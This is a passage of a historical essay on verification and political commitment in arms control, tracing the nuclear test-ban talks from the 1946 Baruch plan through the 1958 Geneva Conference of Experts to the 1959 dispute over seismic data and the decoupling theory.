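# Technical verification studies and political commitment in arms control, from the nuclear test ban to AI training compute

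## The dispute over which comes first

In arms control, states agree to limit the weapons they build, test, keep or use. Before accepting a limit, governments usually want to know whether they would detect cheating by another party, and since 1946 they have repeatedly asked scientists and engineers to study that question. They have disagreed about whether the experts should do so before governments commit to a limit, after they commit, or while diplomats negotiate. The same disagreement has returned in proposals to limit training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model.

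The earliest form of this dispute held up nuclear arms control for more than a decade. *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, by the historian Kai-Henrik Barth, describes how from 1946 to 1957 the United States held that a working system of control had to come before any political agreement, while the Soviet Union insisted on banning the bomb first.

### Terms

Verification means collecting evidence about a party's actions and judging whether they comply with an agreement. Monitoring is only the collection of evidence. Seismologists monitor when they record a tremor, and a government completes the verification when it decides whether the tremor was a forbidden nuclear test.

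On-site inspection is a visit by foreign or international inspectors to the site of a declared activity or suspected violation. National technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and other remote systems, which it uses without the other side's help. No satellite flew until October 1957, so the early arguments about control were mostly about admitting inspectors.

A detection threshold is the smallest violation that a system detects with a stated reliability. For a nuclear test ban, it might be an underground explosion of one kiloton (the energy of a thousand tons of TNT), detected nine times out of ten. The size means little without the reliability, because the same instruments will sometimes detect smaller explosions.

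### Control first or the ban first

On 24 January 1946, the United Nations General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission and asked it to propose ways to eliminate atomic weapons and to use inspection to protect states that kept their word. The American representative, Bernard Baruch, presented his government's plan on 14 June. An international authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. According to the US Department of Energy, Baruch himself added the veto provision. Lawrence Finkelstein (1962) notes in *Arms Inspection*, a survey published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that the United States would give up its bombs only once an adequate control system was in effect.

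The Soviet plan of the same month reversed the order. States would renounce atomic weapons and destroy all stocks within three months of the treaty's entry into force, and pass laws to punish violators within a further six months. Soviet diplomats later made clear that they would accept international controls only after the prohibitions had taken effect. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs, so the order determined who would carry the risk in the meantime. The Soviet plan would have required the Americans to scrap their weapons before any inspector entered the Soviet Union, while the American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and plants to foreigners when the American bombs still existed.

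Both governments had serious reasons. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of the early talks on a comprehensive test ban treaty, reports the Soviet argument that intrusive inspection without a prior treaty commitment would help American espionage. People in the West feared that the Soviet Union, as a closed society, could take the lead by testing weapons in secret. Finkelstein adds that secrecy was worth more to the Soviet Union than to the Western countries because its military strength and system of government depended on it. If he is right, inspection did the Soviet Union some harm even when inspectors found no violations, so it had little reason to admit them before it had a treaty in return.

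However, the question of which comes first may not always have been the real obstacle. Finkelstein suspected that both governments sometimes chose to argue over inspection because they did not want to negotiate which weapons to give up. He cites the British politician Philip Noel-Baker, who argued that the disagreements of 1952 and of 1954 to 1957 were about the reductions themselves.

The positions shifted after Stalin's death. *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament* (Clemens and Griffiths, 1965) reports that in September 1954 the Soviet Union stopped demanding a nuclear ban that would apply regardless of control measures. By the following spring, much of the remaining dispute was about timing. Western governments wanted inspectors in position before each stage of disarmament began, and wanted the inspectors' report to decide whether the next stage could start. The Soviet Union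 wanted inspectors in position as each stage began, and wanted each stage to last a fixed six to twelve months, whatever the inspectors reported.

On 10 May 1955, the Soviet government conceded that a state could make atomic and hydrogen bombs while evading any international inspectorate. "It is possible to have controllers, but not to exert control," Premier Nikolai Bulganin told a Warsaw Pact conference the next day. Western governments had insisted for years that stockpiles could be hidden, so the two sides now agreed on the technical problem but drew different conclusions from it. The Soviet government proposed to settle the main political disputes of the cold war early and to place control posts at ports, railway junctions and airfields to guard against surprise attack. It expected better relations to then make fuller disarmament possible. The United States put a "reservation" on all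 its earlier disarmament positions in September 1955, and the Western delegates called for more research on control.

### What the scientists concluded in 1946

Diplomats had already referred the problem to scientists once. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946) contains the scientists' findings and an account of how the request came about. In July 1946 the delegates could not agree whether to negotiate a convention that only outlawed atomic weapons or to make the ban part of a general plan of control. On 31 July the committee debating the matter asked a panel of scientific advisers, one from each of the twelve member countries, whether effective control of atomic energy was possible and by what methods. A few days later the committee suspended its meetings until it had the answer.

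The scientists met almost daily and had a report by the end of August. They used only published material, which consisted of the pre-war physics literature and the information released after the bombing of Hiroshima. They traced the raw material through the industry. As far as anyone knew, nuclear fuel came only from uranium and thorium, and most of the steps needed for peaceful purposes were also needed for bombs. An inspectorate could therefore look for diversion at each step. Safeguards seemed fairly easy at the mines. The plants that produced concentrated fuel needed the closest attention, because their product could go straight into weapons.

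Secret activity was harder to assess. A hidden plant for making nuclear fuel would be a large and unusual industrial undertaking, although a state might split it into smaller units to make it harder to detect. A hidden workshop that turned diverted fuel into bombs could be quite small, and inspectors would find it extremely hard to locate. The scientists thought the best protection against secret work was effective safeguards on the known, peaceful plants.

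They found no basis in the available facts for supposing effective control to be technologically unfeasible. They did not claim to have a system that would work, and they recommended no particular one. They also expressly left aside whether control was politically feasible. Without a specific system, nobody could say how much an inspectorate would detect, because that depends on its powers. An American government committee had met the same difficulty in January. According to the US State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), its members decided that they could not consider controls apart from the plan to which the controls belonged, and also that they first needed a report on the facts.

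All twelve members of the scientific panel voted for their report on 26 September. The Soviet member attached a reservation that most of the conclusions were "hypothetical and conditional" because the information was limited and incomplete.

The agreement broke down when the diplomats' committee, with experts attending, went on to work out which safeguards each kind of plant would need. The committee found that inspectors could not rely on a material balance (an account of all the uranium entering and leaving) at plants that separated isotopes, and concluded that an international agency would have to manage such plants. This remedy for a technical measurement problem was close to what Baruch had proposed in June, and it required a government to hand over part of its industry. The UN Atomic Energy Commission also stated in its general findings that a treaty outlawing atomic weapons would fail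 on its own.

The Soviet delegate took no part in discussing the draft of this larger report. The Polish delegate objected that no resolution or report would be useful until the permanent members of the Security Council agreed completely on principle. On 30 December, ten members voted to send the report to the Security Council, none voted against, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained (reprinted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023).

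### Melman's study of 1958

Unofficial experts could study inspection without waiting for delegates to agree on anything. Seymour Melman's *Inspection for Disarmament* (1958) reports a study begun in January 1957, when no disarmament agreement was in sight. In place of an agreement, Melman had his contributors assume that states urgently wanted extensive disarmament and would find it politically feasible once they were satisfied that they could monitor against evasion. He treated the sequence of steps towards disarmament as a matter of policy outside his scope.

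Melman's main finding was that experts could design "workable" inspection, which he defined as making evasion extremely difficult. Nobody could guarantee perfect compliance. He decided what inspectors had to catch by starting from the damage that a successful cheat could do. He estimated that 200 to 400 large missiles, about half of them reaching their targets, could devastate any of the world's larger land areas. An intercontinental missile cost about $2 million to make, or 400,000 hours of labour at $5 an hour. At 2,000 working hours a year, the whole secret force would take 40,000 to 80,000 person-years to build. He argued that work on that scale would be hard to hide.

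The study found that some components were easier to inspect for than others. Airborne computers used parts that any well-stocked radio supplier carried, so an inspector checking the stores could not tell what the parts were for. Precision gyroscopes, which keep a missile on course, needed machine tools that only a few factories could produce, so those factories were a good place to inspect. Because each method of inspection had different weaknesses, Melman wanted inspectors to use several at once. He also set up three "evasion teams" to examine how a cheat might evade inspection, including one on secret production and one on preparations made before the inspectors arrived.

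These findings concern feasibility and are fairly rough. The contributors used no secret information and took the United States as the territory under inspection. Melman acknowledged that Soviet industry published nothing comparable to American census data and trade directories, so his results were hardest to apply to the country that most worried American officials. His definition of workable inspection gives no probability for "extremely difficult". He thought relying on public sources had probably made the analysis too conservative, but allowed that secret technology might bypass some of his control points.

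In one passage he went beyond feasibility and wrote that the gains from relaxing the arms race were well worth the risk that some evasion might succeed. That may have been right, but it does not follow from his contributors' findings about gyroscopes.

### Capability, adequacy and commitment

Melman's remark about risk concerns a different question from his work on factories, and the history is easier to follow with three questions kept separate. The capability question is what a given system would detect, and with what probability. The adequacy question is whether that probability is high enough to accept the limit. The commitment question is whether a government will actually accept the limit, or negotiate one in earnest.

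Suppose that two countries consider a ban on making a certain missile. Each has 100 factories that could produce it, and the draft treaty lets inspectors visit ten of them a year, chosen at random. Assume that a visit always exposes forbidden work at the factory visited. An expert can then calculate the chance of catching a cheat within a year:

| Factories secretly making the missile | Chance of detection in one year |
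|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 42% |
| 20 | 90% |

If each factory can make two missiles a year, the detection threshold at 90 per cent reliability is 40 missiles a year. The expert has answered the capability question, and another expert can check the arithmetic.

Whether 40 missiles are too many for inspectors to miss is a separate question. The answer depends partly on how many missiles of other types a government keeps, since 40 hidden missiles may be a nuisance to a government with 1,000 and a mortal danger to one with 30. It also depends on how far each government trusts its neighbour and what it expects to happen without a treaty. A government's view of the inspection doesn't settle whether it will commit to the ban. It may find the inspection adequate and still refuse because it wants the missile, or it may consider the inspection weak and still sign because an arms race looks worse.

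Experts easily slip from technical questions into political ones. Richards and Zavales say the trouble arises when an evaluation of technical capabilities turns into a review of whether they are acceptable, which they call ultimately a political question. A politician can make the reverse mistake by declaring that nobody could detect cheating because he dislikes a limit. A technical study is expert work on what a monitoring or inspection system could detect, at what cost and with what intrusion. It can correct his claim about detection, but it cannot make him want the limit.

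### Three possible orders

A political commitment here means a government's decision to accept a limit or to negotiate one in earnest, whether or not the decision is legally binding. Technical study can come before it. In 1946 the United States called for a control system in operation, which required more than study, but nobody could design such a system without first working out what it would detect. Melman's project is another example of study coming first.

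Governments can instead commit to a limit in principle first and then let experts work out how to verify it. The Soviet plan of 1946 followed this order, and Poland favored it too when it objected to writing reports before the great powers had agreed.

Technical study and political commitment can also proceed together, with experts working while diplomats negotiate and each group adjusting to the other. Governments came close to this at the 1957 London disarmament talks. The Soviet Union announced there that it would agree to set up control posts, some on its own territory, before the signing of a test ban, and it accepted a British suggestion that technical working groups study how to monitor one. In April 1958, less than three months before the experts met in Geneva, President Eisenhower and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev were still arguing in their letters about which should come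 first.

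## The 1958 Conference of Experts on a nuclear test ban

In the summer of 1958, scientists from eight countries met in Geneva for seven weeks to work out how to monitor a ban on nuclear tests. No government had yet agreed to a ban. The United States had proposed the meeting, and at its end the Eastern and Western scientists issued a joint report. The conference is the fullest historical trial of the idea that experts should study verification before governments commit themselves.

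### The Bethe panel

American scientists had already studied the problem among themselves that spring. In January, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the National Security Council that nuclear testing was causing the United States propaganda losses, and James Killian, President Eisenhower's new science adviser, offered a study. According to *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966), a history of the test-ban talks based partly on interviews with participants, the study panel was to examine how a ban would affect American and Soviet weapons development and how far evasion could be detected. Hans Bethe, a physicist at Cornell University, chaired the panel. All its members worked on nuclear weapons or test detection, and none was a seismologist.

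The panel finished its report to the National Security Council on 27 March. The government has since released the text, with most of the explosion sizes removed. The panel concluded that a practical system could detect and identify nuclear explosions in the Soviet Union and China, except for some small underground tests. The system would need about 70 stations in the two countries, mobile teams with immediate access to suspicious sites, and the right to fly over parts of both countries on certain occasions. It would take about two years to set up.

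Underground tests were the hardest to identify because small earthquakes produce similar seismic signals. The panel considered some 2,500 earth tremors a year above a certain size and expected about 45 seismic stations to identify 88 per cent of them as earthquakes, leaving about 300 a year unexplained. Among tremors above a larger size, only about 35 a year would remain unexplained. The panel also warned that the relationship between the size of an explosion and the strength of its seismic signal was not well known, and that compressible material around a bomb might weaken the signal. It wanted further nuclear tests to study these effects.

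Herbert Scoville, the panel member from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), dissented on how much detection was enough. He thought far fewer stations, together with inspection teams on the ground, would deter the Soviet Union from any significant programme of secret tests, even if they might miss a single very small test. He also thought flights to collect air samples were not essential.

In the released text, the panel's members state that they had not agreed whether an end to testing would be a net military advantage. They still called their system "adequate" for safeguarding an agreement, although its adequacy depended partly on the military effects of a ban, which they had not worked out. Later accounts make the panel sound more decided. Jacobson and Stein, who wrote before the text was public, describe a more or less unanimous view that stopping tests soon would serve American interests.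 Richards and Zavales also credit the panel with a system of only 24 stations in the Soviet Union.

Bethe presented the findings to the National Security Council in early April. Its members spent about forty minutes on the military balance and about five on detection, although the panel had given the two subjects equal space. The President's Science Advisory Committee then recommended that the United States complete its planned 1958 tests, after which it could risk a suspension.

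### "Necessary preliminaries"

By then the Soviet Union had made the first public move. It completed a large series of tests on 22 March, and on 31 March its legislature resolved to stop testing but warned that the country might resume if the other nuclear powers continued. The United States was about to begin its own series. On 4 April the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to Eisenhower urging him to stop too. Eisenhower's *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R.* of 8 April proposed instead that both sides put their technicians to work at once on the control measures that disarmament would require.

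Dulles apparently drafted this letter himself. He thought Khrushchev was extremely unlikely to accept, and he expected a propaganda gain either way. It was also unclear how much the letter offered. Until then the United States had tied any test ban to a halt in the production of nuclear weapons. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the letter describes a telephone call that morning in which Eisenhower and Dulles discussed whether they were now willing to study inspection for a test ban alone. Eisenhower thought the matter "not an easy one".

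Khrushchev replied on 22 April that experts could contribute nothing to disarmament until governments had agreed, and that studying control would only cause delay. On 28 April Eisenhower answered that technical studies would help governments reach the agreement Khrushchev said he wanted. He called them "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". On 9 May Khrushchev again belittled the need for technical talks, but accepted them. American officials, most of whom were surprised, could only guess at his reasons. The Soviet Union had just finished its own tests, so a ban would have stopped American testing when it suited Moscow. He may also have noticed that Eisenhower was now discussing a test ban apart from other disarmament measures, as the Soviet Union had long wanted.

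The two governments read Eisenhower's sentence differently. According to Richards and Zavales, the Soviet side took it to mean that the technical talks were a formality on the way to a treaty, while the American side thought the talks would explore whether a treaty was feasible at all. The letter supports both readings. Its reference to putting a decision into effect implies that a decision had been made, and in a passage that Barth quotes, Eisenhower added that an agreement could begin to operate very soon after ratification if experts had already settled the practicalities. But he also asked whether both sides would not be better placed to reach agreements if they shared an understanding of what they could detect, which implies that the decision was still open.

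Further letters did not resolve the disagreement. The Soviet government insisted that success at the conference would oblige governments to stop testing. In his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev* of 10 June, Eisenhower (1958) described the talks as "without commitment" on how a test suspension would relate to other disarmament measures.

The United States had not settled its own position either. The State Department had drafted the letter of 28 April and sent it without consulting the Department of Defense or the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear weapons programme. Both opposed a stand-alone test ban. Officials had no agreed plan for what to do if Khrushchev accepted.

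### Instructions and delegations

In early June, Dulles met the three American members of the Western delegation. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he told them that their mission was purely technical. Officials in Washington would decide whether a system with a given level of capability was sufficient, though they would give heavy weight to the scientists' views on the technical issues. Dulles added that he didn't think a perfect system was necessary, and that a lesser one might do if it made cheating too risky for the Soviet Union.

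He was less careful in public. A few days earlier he had reserved for Washington the judgment of whether a system was good enough, but at a press conference on 10 June he suggested that the experts might find a system imperfect but "good enough", with perhaps a 75 per cent chance of catching any evasion. He also said he expected no need for political guidance.

Washington did not decide before the conference how small an explosion the system had to catch, although various scientists had urged it to. One of the few political instructions the Americans received was that the system must cover mainland China. Because the United States did not recognise the Chinese government, they had to avoid mentioning China and ask instead for a "worldwide" system. The British scientists had few instructions beyond being urged to help bring about an agreement.

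The make-up of the American team also suggests that officials did not see the task as purely technical, since they balanced the team by opinion on a test ban. James Fisk, a vice-president of Bell Telephone Laboratories, led the Western side and had a reputation for neutrality. Robert Bacher mildly favoured a ban, and Ernest Lawrence opposed it. The chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission had first proposed Edward Teller, the best-known advocate of further testing, but met so much resistance that he suggested Lawrence instead. Lawrence fell ill during the conference and went home, but other scientists from his laboratory stayed as advisers and kept in touch with Teller in California by cable and telephone.

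The Western delegates included no diplomats, and their three State Department advisers were junior. The Soviet delegation, under the geophysicist Yevgeni Fedorov, included several eminent scientists and a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin of the Foreign Ministry. Tsarapkin never spoke in the formal sessions, but it was obvious to the participants that he played a crucial part in deciding the Eastern position.

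### One underground test

The conference opened on 1 July with a dispute over its purpose. The Soviet delegates wanted both sides to agree in advance that testing would stop if the experts succeeded. The Western delegates refused. Scoville, an adviser to the Western side, recalls in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* that the Soviet delegates asked for a day's delay, obviously to get instructions, and then gave way. Technical discussion began on 4 July.

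The experts discussed the methods of detection one at a time. The Soviet scientists generally argued from theory that detection would be easy, while the Western scientists argued from measurements that it would be harder. For detection by sound waves, the Soviet delegates proposed ranges they had calculated for ideal conditions. Three Western scientists analyzed more than 200 observations of nuclear tests overnight and showed that the practical ranges were much shorter. The Soviet side accepted the Western text with minor changes.

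The experts found it harder to agree on how to collect radioactive debris, which is the only conclusive proof of a nuclear explosion. The Western experts wanted to use aircraft because samples from the air were fresher and more reliable. The Soviet delegates said that ground stations were enough. Scoville thought their technical case was unsound and that they were really worried about spying. After several weeks, the two sides agreed that aircraft could sometimes collect samples over national territory, provided that each country flew its own planes along routes fixed in advance, with foreign observers on board. This wording was the only part of the report that the Western scientists sent to Washington for approval.

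Both sides kept their own detection networks secret, so neither could check the other's claims. Fedorov once tried to strengthen his case by saying that Soviet stations had detected 32 explosions in the current American series in the Pacific, although the Americans had announced only 14. The Americans had planned 32, but two had failed, so the Western scientists concluded that his figure came from a source other than detection instruments, possibly Soviet ships listening to American radio traffic.

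Only seismic waves could give the first sign of a deep underground explosion, and the experts had data from just one such test. This was Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton explosion in Nevada on 19 September 1957, which the Americans had prepared quickly and with few instruments. Seismic stations up to about 650 miles away recorded it, but only two stations farther away did. The more distant one was in Alaska, about 2,350 miles from the test, and analysts might have missed the signal there if they had not known about the explosion in advance. Investigators on the ground knew exactly where the bomb had gone off but still took more than two months to find radioactive material. The experts had to estimate from this one test what signals larger and smaller explosions would produce in any kind of rock.

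Because data were scarce, American experts had already given very different public estimates of how many stations were needed. Harrison Brown, of the California Institute of Technology, thought ten stations in the Soviet Union would be enough. Frank Press, a seismologist at the same institute, thought even a hundred might miss some explosions of two kilotons or more. The estimates differed partly because there was no agreed detection threshold, and a network built to detect only large explosions needs fewer stations.

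To tell earthquakes from explosions, the Western scientists relied on the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the first movement should be upward at every station. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so some stations should record a downward movement first. A clear downward first movement therefore identifies an earthquake. Seismic records alone could not prove that an event was an explosion, because the accused government could say that it had been an earthquake. The experts agreed that the system would identify 90 per cent of earthquakes only if at least five stations received a clear first movement from each.

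### From 100 posts to 170

When the experts began designing a whole system, Fedorov immediately proposed 100 to 110 control posts around the world. He had spaced them mainly to detect sound waves from explosions in the air. For underground tests, he would also rely on existing seismic stations. The Western scientists objected that many of these stations had poor equipment, and that a government could cheat by switching a few wires in its own seismographs to make an explosion's record look like an earthquake's.

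Two American physicists, Harold Brown, aged 29, and Richard Latter, aged 35, had the job of designing an alternative. They set out to identify 90 per cent of one-kiloton underground explosions and required a clear first movement at five stations. They calculated that this would take about 650 posts. The Americans insisted that the figure was an analysis and not a proposal, and Fedorov made clear that the Soviet Union would not accept such a system.

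On 5 August the British physicist William Penney read out a third design that the Western side had agreed on. It used the same kind of analysis as Brown and Latter's but aimed at good performance from five kilotons upwards. This reduced the number of land posts to between 160 and 170, with about ten ships.

| Design | Control posts | Expected performance underground |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet proposal | 100 to 110 | By Western estimates, identifies 5% of explosions of 1 kiloton, 50% at 5 kilotons and 90% at 20 kilotons |
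| Brown and Latter | About 650 | Identifies 90% of explosions of 1 kiloton |
| Penney | 160 to 170 on land, about 10 ships | Identifies about 90% of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion, and a small percentage of those equal to 1 kiloton |

The percentages for the Soviet proposal come from Jacobson and Stein. Richards and Zavales give the same percentages for the seismic stations that already existed, which would rate those stations more highly than the Western delegates did.

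The number of posts fell from 650 to about 170 because the Western scientists decided to tolerate more uncertainty about explosions between one and five kilotons, not because of a discovery about earthquakes. Weapons designers were interested in explosions of that size and smaller, because small battlefield weapons had low yields. Jacobson and Stein note that the system would probably have missed experiments for a neutron bomb, a weapon meant to kill mainly by radiation. Whether the United States could accept that was a question of adequacy, the kind Dulles had said Washington would answer.

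Fisk first suggested that the experts list all three systems in their report, with the capabilities and limitations of each, and leave governments to choose. Fedorov would consider only a report that recommended a single system. In the six days before the next formal meeting, Fisk tried desperately to find out from Washington whether Penney's system would be an acceptable risk, but he could not get that assurance. On 11 August the two sides agreed to recommend a system similar to Penney's.

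According to Scoville, the Soviet scientists had calculated that a five-kiloton system would need 130 posts, but they accepted the higher Western figure near the end of the conference. The Soviet Union would have had 15 to 20 posts on its territory, each with a staff of 30 or more.

The experts also estimated that the network would leave 20 to 100 suspicious events a year unexplained, counting only those equivalent to about five kilotons or more. Richards and Zavales attribute the lower figure to the Soviet side and the higher one to the Americans. If the network identified nine earthquakes in ten, these figures imply between 200 and 1,000 earthquakes of this size a year. The two sides therefore disagreed widely about how many such earthquakes occur and how often foreign inspectors might ask to visit a site. Below five kilotons, the system would leave many more events unexplained. Scoville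 expected inspectors to choose some of these at random, so that nobody planning a small test could be sure of escaping a visit.

### What the experts left open

The conference ended on 21 August. In their public statement, the experts concluded that it was technically feasible to set up "a workable and effective control system", with "certain capabilities and limitations". They did not release the full report for several days. Jacobson and Stein suspect that most readers took the statement to mean that controls for a test ban were feasible, and overlooked the qualification. The word "effective" also went beyond describing what the system could do, because it implied that the system was good enough.

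The largest gap was that the experts did not settle who would decide when to inspect. They wrote that the international control body "can send" a team to the site of an event that it could not identify. The Western scientists had wanted any unexplained signal above a given size to trigger a visit automatically. According to Richards and Zavales, the Soviet side wanted the control commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member. A state could then block the inspection of its own test. Scoville wrote that without inspections, the system could not prevent deep underground tests of even moderate size.

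Deliberate evasion also received little attention. Before the conference, Fisk had given Dulles a list of questions for the talks, including whether a state could make a 50-kiloton underground test look like a ten-kiloton or even a one-kiloton test. At Geneva, Bethe presented a paper arguing that nobody could greatly weaken the seismic signal of an underground explosion. Other American scientists described ways of shielding a test or making it hard to identify, but the Soviet delegates tended to dismiss these ideas. Teller later complained that the experts had not discussed deliberate evasion. They had discussed it, but they mentioned it only in passing in their report.

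The experts recommended no method for detecting tests at very high altitude because they had almost no data. They also left out the staffing of the posts. Fedorov had suggested that one or two foreigners at each post would be enough. The Western scientists declined to discuss this, saying it was political, although they had just chosen a threshold, which was also a political decision.

### Eisenhower's offer

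Fisk and Penney had told their governments the probable outcome several days before the conference ended. A small group of senior officials in Washington, later known as the Committee of Principals, prepared the American response. The State Department wanted to propose negotiations, partly to satisfy public opinion and partly to explore Soviet intentions. The Department of Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission still believed that a test ban on its own would endanger American security. France, which was developing its own bomb, also objected, but the United States largely disregarded its objections.

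On 22 August, the day after the conference closed, Eisenhower offered to begin negotiating a treaty on 31 October, based on the experts' report. The United States would stop testing for one year from the start of the talks, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. It would then extend the halt a year at a time, provided that the inspection system was installed and working and that progress on other arms control was satisfactory. The officials who opposed a separate test ban had insisted on the condition about other arms control, and the one-year limit was partly meant to placate them. The October start also gave the United States more than two months to continue its current tests. Britain issued a similar statement.

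Khrushchev's reply appeared in *Pravda* on 29 August. He accepted the date and the experts' recommendations, which he said proved that the Soviet Union had been right. He rejected both of Eisenhower's conditions and called a one-year halt meaningless because a new series of tests took a year to prepare.

### Had the scientists committed their government?

Richards and Zavales write that many observers believed the Soviet Union had manoeuvred the United States into a test ban by getting agreement on Penney's system. Teller argued that the conference's report did not stress the system's weaknesses enough, and he compared the problem to that of police trying to catch bootleggers, who have a great advantage.

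The critics had a point about the sequence of events. American officials had said for years that the main obstacle to disarmament was the lack of agreed controls, so refusing to negotiate became awkward for the United States once scientists from both sides had recommended a system. The scientists had also picked a threshold without knowing whether their government could accept it. Jacobson and Stein add that many of the Western scientists seem not to have realised at first that their work would become the basis for diplomacy.

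The responsibility for this lies mostly with the officials who sent the scientists. Dulles had promised that Washington would judge what was adequate, but it did not do so before the conference or in the week when Fisk asked for a judgment. Eisenhower was still free to turn the system down, and the strong disagreement among his advisers about a ban gave him reasons to do so. The offer of a year without tests came from the State Department's concern for public opinion and the mood of the talks, and the experts' conclusions did not require it. The scientists made it harder to refuse to negotiate, but Eisenhower made the political commitment and attached conditions to it.

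The scientists did, however, help to break the twelve-year deadlock over whether control or the ban should come first. The Soviet delegates accepted foreign observers on sampling flights, 15 to 20 control posts on Soviet territory and, in principle, visits to suspicious sites. Scoville saw these as major political concessions. Colleagues he arrived with had suspected that the Soviet Union wanted a ban in order to test in secret, but he reported that every Western representative he discussed this with had changed his mind. He also noted that the Soviet side had pressed for a system sensitive to one kiloton, which a government planning to cheat would be unlikely to want. His argument is weakened by the Soviet offer of only about 100 posts, which by Western calculations could not provide that sensitivity.

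The deadlock had also begun to ease before the scientists met. The Soviet Union had accepted control posts in principle in 1957, and Eisenhower had moved towards treating a test ban separately in his letters. The conference added a specific system that both sides had endorsed, so diplomats could now argue about particular posts, staff and inspections.

That was also a risk, because the experts had put firm numbers on things they had very little evidence about. A government that has built its negotiating position on an agreed report has reason to defend it, even when scientists would correct it. Within months, seismic data from new American tests cast doubt on the estimates behind the figure of 170 to 180 posts, counting the ships, but the figure remained the basis for negotiation for the next three years.

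## The test-ban science dispute of 1959 to 1963

The new data came from Hardtack II, a series of American tests in Nevada that ended on 30 October 1958, the day before treaty negotiations opened in Geneva. That summer, the experts had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, Rainier. Hardtack II added eight more by Jacobson and Stein's count, or seven by Barth's. Only two, Logan at 5 kilotons and Blanca at 19, gave seismologists enough data to judge what a control system could detect.

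### What Hardtack II changed

Seismologists measure a tremor's strength by its magnitude, and each whole step on the scale means ground motion ten times as large. They had put Rainier at magnitude 4.25, and they now lowered it to 4.06. The earlier figure averaged readings from seven stations but left out three others within the same distance that had recorded nothing, which made Rainier look stronger than it was. If an explosion of a given size produced a weaker signal, more earthquakes could be confused with it, because small earthquakes are far more common than large ones. But the correction was small, and both figures had a margin of error of 0.4.

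Logan and Blanca also produced weaker first movements of the ground than the experts had expected. The Geneva system was to recognise earthquakes by a downward first movement at some stations. If background noise hides the small upward push from an explosion, an analyst may notice only the downward swing that follows and mistake the explosion for an earthquake. American scientists concluded that the first movement had to be three times as strong as the noise, rather than twice as strong, as the experts had assumed.

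The scientists who first briefed the Western negotiators, in late November, thought the new results were within experimental error. The assessment became more pessimistic as a special panel and then the President's Science Advisory Committee reviewed it. Some members of the committee later felt they had approved the findings too hastily. Eisenhower was furious by one account, but he decided that the government had to tell the truth. It could hardly have hidden the results anyway, since many seismic records were public and opponents of a ban could have leaked the rest.

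On 5 January 1959 the American negotiator, James Wadsworth, gave the findings to his Soviet counterpart, Semyon Tsarapkin. According to Richards and Zavales, Wadsworth explained that the system would reliably identify events only from about 20 kilotons, rather than five. The experts had expected 20 to 100 unexplained events a year equivalent to five kilotons or more, and the Americans now expected at least ten times as many. Three weeks later Carl Romney, the Air Force seismologist who had led the analysis, told a Senate subcommittee that the number was probably between 700 and 3,000.

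He presented the data without proposing a remedy. Officials in Washington had never agreed on the detection threshold they needed, so they had no common view of what to do when the threshold changed. Jacobson and Stein think any proposal acceptable to every agency would have required such large changes to the Geneva system that it might have ended the talks.

### The Soviet refusal

Tsarapkin refused to discuss the new data. He argued that negotiators needed a fixed basis and already had one in the experts' report. Somebody could always discover new information, he said, and the control organisation could deal with it after the treaty came into force. He also expected scientific progress to make detection easier, and he accused the Western governments of wanting to wreck the conference or open the way for spies.

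Two Soviet scientists replied on technical grounds in *Pravda* on 20 January. They said that the American seismographs did not match the specifications in the 1958 report, and that the change in Rainier's magnitude was within experimental error. Both statements were true, although no permanent station had instruments that matched the specifications.

The Soviet government had a practical reason to resist. In December the Western delegations had proposed inspecting the site of every unidentified event of five kilotons or more, and a fifth of the smaller ones, so a higher estimate of the number of earthquakes that could not be told apart from explosions would mean more foreign inspections. Killian had appointed a panel under Lloyd Berkner, the president of a research consortium, to look for ways to restore the system's performance. In March the panel estimated that the experts' network would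 leave 1,500 events of five kilotons or more unidentified each year worldwide, or 300 if each station used 100 seismometers instead of ten and analysts applied tests besides first motion.

On 30 January the Soviet Union asked for a veto over each decision to send inspectors. Around the same time Yevgeni Fedorov, who had led the Soviet experts in 1958, privately suggested to a British diplomat that the two sides instead agree on a fixed number of inspections a year. He mentioned figures from about three to more than twenty. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan put the idea to Khrushchev in Moscow a few weeks later. With a quota, the Soviet Union would know in advance how many visits it had to accept, whatever seismologists discovered about earthquakes.

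### The decoupling theory

Meanwhile, American scientists had found a more serious problem. After the 1958 conference, Edward Teller asked colleagues at his laboratory in Livermore, California, and at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, to find ways to evade the Geneva system. Most of their ideas were impractical, but the exception came from Albert Latter, a RAND physicist who opposed a test ban.

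An explosion packed tightly in rock crushes and cracks the rock around it and sends out strong seismic waves. Latter calculated that in a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls would be low enough for the rock to spring back undamaged, making the signal up to 300 times weaker, an effect physicists call decoupling. At the full factor of 300, the signal from a 300-kiloton explosion would look like that of a tightly packed explosion of about one kiloton.

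Latter's theory required a spherical hole 360 feet across and 3,000 feet underground to muffle a ten-kiloton explosion. If the volume has to grow in proportion to the explosion, 300 kilotons would need a sphere more than 1,100 feet across. Many scientists doubted that anyone could dig such a hole, let alone in secret. Bethe, who had argued at Geneva in 1958 that nobody could muffle an explosion in this way, accepted the theory at once and put the possible reduction at a factor of 700.

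The Berkner panel heard both estimates but mentioned only a reduction by "a factor of ten or more" in its published findings. Jacobson and Stein call this grossly misleading. The government kept the theory secret for most of 1959, partly because it feared teaching the Soviet Union how to cheat. American politicians therefore argued in public about Hardtack II, while those who knew of the theory worried more about the cavities.

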